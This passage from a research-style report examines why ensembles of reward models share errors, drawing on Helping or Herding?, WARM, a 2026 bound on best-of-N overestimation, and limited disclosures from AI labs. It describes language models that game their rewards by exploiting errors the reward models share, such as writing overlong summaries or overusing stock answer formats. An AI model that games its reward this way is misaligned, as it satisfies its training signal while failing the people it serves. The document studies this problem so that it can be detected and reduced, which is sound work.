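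| Number of models | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.3$ | $r = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.61 |

With a correlation of 0.6, five models leave 68% of the variance, and another 45 hardly help.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much sharing a backbone reduces the independence of reward models. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five versions of Google's T5 language model that differed only in their random seed. They then fine-tuned each version five times on the same preference data, using different seeds, to produce 25 reward models per size and task. These models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs.

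When one reward model picked the best of several answers, other models from the same pretraining run also scored that answer highly, while models from other runs scored it noticeably lower. For both summaries and chat answers, two models from different runs disagreed on the best of 16 more than half the time. Ensembles of five models from different pretraining runs therefore worked better than ensembles of five from the same run, and both beat a single model.

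Neither kind of ensemble removed the errors that all its members shared. Language models trained on rewards from the ensembles still wrote overlong summaries when the reward was for quality and overly short ones when it was for factual accuracy, and chat models overused stock answer formats. This isn't a test of models from different developers, because the five backbones had the same architecture and source of text, and the reward models were trained on the same preference pairs. It does show that different random seeds can't correct errors that every model learns from the same data.

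*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the weights of several reward models instead of their scores, so the result takes no more compute to run than one model. This only works if the models come from the same pretrained model and have stayed fairly close to it. In a summarization experiment, a language model trained with the averaged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. But the preference labels came from a single language model, PaLM-L, which also served as the standard for the comparison, so any PaLM-L bias that all the reward models learned would have counted as quality.

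In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that an ensemble's scores alone don't identify an error that all its models share, so disagreement among the models can't reveal it either. For example, if five models each give an answer a 7, the answer may deserve a 7, or it may deserve a 5 and all five models may overrate it by 2.

They also calculate that in best-of-N, if the errors are normally distributed, the chosen answer's average score across the reward models overstates its quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln N}$ in expectation, where $v$ is the error variance of the average. This bound excludes any constant that the models add to the score of every answer to the prompt. For 64 answers and a single-model variance of 1, the bound is 2.9 with one reward model, 1.3 with five independent ones and 2.4 with five whose errors have a correlation of 0.6.

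Finding errors that all the reward models in an ensemble share takes a reference from outside the ensemble, such as human judgments or a program that checks the answer. A stronger LLM judge is a risky substitute. Afrin and Shihab show that the judge's random errors, like wrong benchmark labels, look exactly like an error that all the reward models share. They suggest using two references whose errors are unrelated.

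### What closed laboratories have disclosed

The reward models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini aren't public, so outsiders can't run these tests on them. Their developers' papers give few details about which checkpoints the reward models were trained from. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o rollback, for instance, doesn't name its reward models' starting weights. *Helping or Herding?* and *WARM* come from Google researchers, but both describe experiments with small models, not how Google trains Gemini.

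In a 2022 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained two reward models on separate halves of their preference data, then used one to train a language model and the other to measure the result. Both reward models' scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the language model moved further from its starting point, so their errors were at least partly different. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both reward models had the same pretraining data, so the second may have missed errors that it shared with the first.

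StackExchange preference data appears in reports from three companies. Anthropic used it in preference pretraining, Alibaba in WorldPM, and Meta in its reward models for Llama 2. Meta trained those models on about 1.5 million public pairs and 1.4 million of its own, and a substantial part of the public pairs came from StackExchange, according to Liu and colleagues' first Skywork paper. None of these reports compares the companies' reward models on the same answers, and the Anthropic and Meta reports describe systems several generations old.
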